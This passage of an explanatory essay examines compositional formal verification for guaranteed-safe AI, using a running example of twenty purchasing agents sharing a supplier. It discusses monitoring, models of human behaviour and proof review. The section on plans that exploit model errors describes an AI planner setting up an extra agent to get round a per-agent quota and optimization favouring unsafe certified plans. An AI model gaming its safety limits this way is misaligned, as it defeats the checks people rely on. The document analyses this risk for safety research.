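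Under a further rule, a certificate for a simple model also covers a more detailed one if every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one. Capucci and Myers apply their framework to random processes and to systems that change continuously, where strong coupling can make the wiring check fail just as it breaks the small-gain condition. They have worked out the algebra but leave practical tools to future work, so they report no run times.

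### Twenty purchasing agents

Suppose a supplier can deliver 1,000 units a day, and 20 companies each have an AI agent that buys from it. Each agent guarantees that it will order at most 60 units a day. The supplier guarantees that it will deliver every order the same day, assuming that day's orders total at most 1,000 units.

Let b be the supplier's backlog at the start of a day, b′ the backlog at the start of the next, and T the total ordered that day. The supplier's update rule is:

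b′ = max(0, b + T − 1,000)

The safe state is b = 0. If b = 0 and T ≤ 1,000, then b′ = 0, so the supplier's certificate is correct. Each agent's certificate is correct too, because its program never orders more than 60. If x₁ to x₂₀ are the 20 orders, the wiring diagram sets T = x₁ + … + x₂₀, and its certificate requires:

if every xᵢ ≤ 60, then x₁ + … + x₂₀ ≤ 1,000.

This is false, because 20 × 60 = 1,200. Every agent can keep its contract while the backlog grows by 200 units a day. The supplier doesn't break its contract either, because its assumption has failed.

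A quota of 50 fixes the proof, since 20 × 50 = 1,000. The check takes one multiplication, however complicated the agents' programs are, as long as the diagram is correct.

The diagram includes 20 buyers, but no agent can find out that number by examining its own program. If a twenty-first company starts buying with the same quota, demand can reach 1,050, even though all the earlier proofs about individual agents are still correct. Someone has to know about the new buyer, lower everyone's quota to 47 and make the agents obey it. A manager can do this within a single firm, but buyers on an open market may be competitors with no reason to reveal how many agents they run, and competition law may restrict how far they can agree on quantities.

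The quota also blocks harmless orders. On a day when one company needs 200 units and the other 19 need 20 each, the total is only 580, but the quota limits the first company to 50.

### Modules made of smaller verified modules

Dalrymple and his co-authors cite *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) as a source for the idea of building world models from modules. The paper proposes that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a proof of its own safety. A program consists of packages, which consist of smaller functions, and each package and function can have its own proof. AI systems could build large libraries of these verified parts.

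Tegmark and Omohundro argue that splitting a proof can make it exponentially easier to find. If each line of a proof offers two choices, a search for a 60-line proof has 2⁶⁰ candidates, or about 10¹⁸. Two separate searches for 30-line proofs have 2 × 2³⁰ candidates in total, or about two billion. The split requires knowing the intermediate result that joins the two halves, and it shortens only the search. The checker must still read all 60 lines unless it has already checked a module and stored the result, as Tegmark and Omohundro also propose.

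They want to extend the approach beyond software with "provable contracts", which are secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action follows a formal rule. To stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus, for example, they would put such checks in biological design software, DNA synthesis machines, computer chips and drones.

The hierarchy works for software because programmers define what each function receives and returns. Some of the physical checks also have clear conditions, such as a drone's permitted flying area. But if a DNA synthesis machine is built to require proof that a sequence is safe for humans, that proof needs a model of the human body, and no library of verified software contains one.

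Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system might find. This follows from a theorem of logic for a system with finitely many states, but only relative to the model. Even if a statement is true, its proof may be too long for anyone to find or check.

### Where one part of society ends

Unlike the parts of a processor, which are connected by wires that engineers chose, the parts of a society have boundaries that nobody chose. The 20 purchasing agents affect one another through the supplier, but they may also do so through prices, staff who talk to each other, or news reports of a shortage. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so even ten such channels per pair would give 1,900 possible influences. Contracts that cover them all could be as complicated as a model of the whole market.

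Dalrymple's 2024 plan partly addresses this by restricting the domain. Early applications should be ones that scientists already understand, that are not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. An existing controller should also be available for comparison. These criteria make it more likely that a checker will have an accurate model, but they exclude much of what people might want a general-purpose AI system to do. In a comment on *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a sceptical reader asks how the approach would handle household robots or a factory designed by a superhuman AI system, or whether these are out of scope.

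A narrow domain may also contain interactions that its model leaves out. The Iberian grid met most of the criteria, but its operators did not foresee how voltage control, load shedding and relay settings would interact.

The supplier could also create the missing interface by running a program that accepts orders until they total 1,000 and rejects the rest. The supplier's assumption then holds regardless of how many agents there are or what they guarantee, and the company that needs 200 units can still get them on days when other orders are low.

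This is an improvement, but it moves the risk to the buyers. The agent that places order 1,001 gets nothing, so its certificate must now cover that case. If all the rejected buyers turn to the same backup supplier, and it can deliver only 100 extra units a day, 200 rejected units will overload it. The backup supplier then needs a limit too, and a buyer that cannot do without the goods needs a reserve. Such interfaces are most useful where all requests must pass through one point and refusing one does little harm.

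### Effects that no contract mentions

Suppose the agents keep to the quota of 50, and the supplier delivers all 1,000 units every day by hiring drivers who used to carry medicines to a hospital. The medicines start to arrive late. The contracts cover orders, backlogs and deliveries of units but not medicines, so every proof is still correct even though the agents have caused harm.

In theory, the definition of guaranteed safe AI rules this out, since it requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. A specification against harming anyone makes the hospital relevant, but the definition provides no procedure for discovering that. The compatibility condition in the tool-calling system has the same limitation.

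Ammann includes run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence, meant to catch what the model misses. The monitor compares incoming observations with the model and reports anomalies. It would detect a drop in the supplier's deliveries to 900 units a day, because the model predicts daily deliveries, but it would detect the late medicines only if someone had connected it to the hospital's data.

A monitor could instead watch many general indicators, such as prices, complaints and delivery times across a city, even if nobody knows in advance which ones matter. If it watches 1,000 indicators and each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, it will raise one false alarm a day on average. If every alarm stops the agents, they will rarely finish a day's work, but if a person investigates first, the harm may continue in the meantime. Broad monitoring therefore works better for slow, reversible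 harms, such as late deliveries, than for the release of a dangerous organism.

### Models of people

The supplier also sells to people, who can order as much as they like. If the model sets no limit on their orders, they could order 1,500 units in a day, and the backlog would grow even if the agents ordered nothing. The checker would then have to reject every plan.

Dalrymple's 2024 plan suggests specifications that avoid this problem. They limit the probability that an AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. On a day when people order 1,500 units, the backlog would occur even without the agents, so ordering nothing now passes. But the model also includes a day when people order exactly 1,000 units, and a single unit ordered by an agent would then cause a backlog. Since the proof has to cover every possible day, the agents can still pass only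 by ordering nothing.

A narrower model might assume that people order at most 200 units a day in total, because sales records show no higher figure. The 20 agents can then have quotas of 40 units each, since 20 × 40 + 200 = 1,000. This certificate allows useful plans, but it depends on an assumption about people that may be false. If a rumour of a shortage leads them to order 500 units, total demand can reach 1,300.

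Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. Suppose the sales records cover 500 days, and people never ordered more than 200 units in a day. If the days are independent and conditions stay the same, we can be 95% confident that people exceed 200 on at most 0.6% of days. That is a useful guarantee for one day, but over 250 working days the union bound on the chance of exceeding 200 at least once is 150%, so it guarantees nothing.

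Conditions may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Similarly, people who find the supplier's shelves empty after the agents have bought their units may start to order early and in bulk. The records from before the agents arrived don't include this behaviour, so a statistical bound calculated from them would not cover it.

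Changing the supplier's rule works better than relying on either model of people alone. The supplier could fill people's orders first and offer the agents only what is left. If people order 200 units, the agents can have up to 800, and if people order 1,000, the agents get none. The agents then never delay a person's order, whatever people do, so the proof can use the model that allows people any behaviour.

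This rule works only if people place their orders before the supplier serves the agents and the supplier knows which orders come from agents. A company could defeat the rule by having an employee type in its agent's orders. It is hard to think of a similar rule for persuasion, public opinion or financial panic that would separate an AI system's influence from the effects of everything else people do.

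### Laws of nature and missing data

Andrew Dickson objects that much of the physical world also lacks usable models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. He adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades.

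AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree with part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone. They reply that a world model can be more exact in some places than others, for example by combining an exact model of a sensor with a loose model of the people around it.

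This answers Dickson where a rough bound is enough. A bridge engineer doesn't need to know the position of every atom in the steel, only a safe lower limit on its strength. Toxicity has no such limit that holds for all molecules, because a small change in a molecule can make it poisonous. A checker could allow only molecules that laboratories have already tested. That would be safe, but AI could not then be used to discover new drugs without further experiments. If a plan depends on both an exact model and a rough one, the guarantee for the plan is no stronger than the rough model allows.

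Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, and people may give a system more freedom after seeing a formal certificate than after ordinary tests.

### Components without a specification

The purchasing agents were easy to describe because their contracts concerned a single number. Companies also want agents to order sensible amounts from reputable suppliers, but no formula defines "sensible" or "reputable". Sanjit Seshia and colleagues raised this problem of AI components without specifications in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

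One remedy is to have an ordinary program, like the Airlock, block any order above 50 units, so the agent itself needs no specification. This works for limits on quantities, payments and recipients. It cannot ensure good judgement, since an agent could order 50 units of the wrong part every day without exceeding the limit.

Another remedy is to test the AI system as a black box and split up its environment instead. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) divides an environment into simple scenarios and the overall specification into smaller ones. The system runs in each scenario separately, and a program combines the statistical results. According to the paper, classic compositional verification does not apply directly to AI systems that engineers can only simulate. Earlier work of this kind handled only specifications that ignore the past.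 The new method also handles those that depend on past events, as long as a finite run is enough to decide them.

This removes the need to specify each part inside the AI system, but somebody must supply the simple scenarios and a simulator. Engineers can list junctions, merges and stretches of road for driving, but nobody has such a list for a market or a political system. Simulating the people in those settings would again require a model of human behaviour.

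### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A capable planner may find the situations in which an assumption fails. The quota of 50 applies to each agent, and the proof assumes 20 agents. A planner trying to get 100 units for its company can set up a second agent in the company's name. Both agents stay within the quota, and if nobody updates the diagram, the certificate still appears to cover them. Even a planner that isn't hostile could do this if it looks for easy ways to get 100 units, because the model contains no rule against new agents.

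As with components tested only in random scenarios, a low average error rate gives little protection when a system searches for the most profitable certified plan. If one certified plan in 1,000 is unsafe because the model is wrong, a system that generates 10,000 certified plans will produce about ten unsafe ones. The plan that looks most profitable may well be one of the ten, because a plan often looks profitable when the model omits a cost or danger.

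Stating the model's uncertainty helps only if the stated error rate holds for the plan the system selects. Engineers could require a plan to be safe in several models, but models built from the same data and theories may all leave out the same thing.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep searching for extreme outcomes. A system told to keep the backlog at zero, for example, has nothing more to gain from the specification once the backlog is zero. But the system's task can still give it a reason to keep searching. An agent that earns its company more money with every unit has a reason to push against the limits of the model, however modest the specification is.

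They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This shows at most that an AI system can contain a good predictor, which people may not be able to read or audit. Proving a plan safe is also harder than planning an attack, because the proof must cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker only has to predict the effects of one plan that works.

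Enforcing the assumption is a better defence than predicting whether it will hold. If the supplier limits its total sales to 1,000, a second agent cannot raise that total or cause a backlog. To exceed the limit, the planner would have to break into the supplier's software, which engineers can verify and isolate from the agents. Every enforced limit depends on software that an AI system cannot alter, so cybersecurity may be a sensible place for ARIA to start, even for people who care mainly about open environments.

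### Who checks the assumptions

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. The programme includes developing ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples.

The amount of review depends on how often plans need new assumptions. If AI systems submit 1,000 certificates a day and each contains one new assumption that takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. If only one certificate in 100 does, a single reviewer can finish in less than two hours. Ten minutes is enough to look up a supplier's capacity, but not to find out how people will react to a shortage.

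The toolkit will include a database that stores models and proofs together and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Adding new facts would not require rechecking all the old ones, so certificates could share a large body of theorems that have already been checked. But if the supplier loses a machine and can make only 800 units a day, the stored theorem about quotas of 50 no longer describes the supplier.

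Companies and regulators also need to trust proofs that someone else produced. Ammann writes that they must have good reason to believe a proof concerns the system in front of them, and she lists this among the programme's open problems. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a program is the one engineers verified. A market has no such fingerprint, so a regulator who receives the certificate for the 20 agents would have to find out independently how many agents are buying that day.
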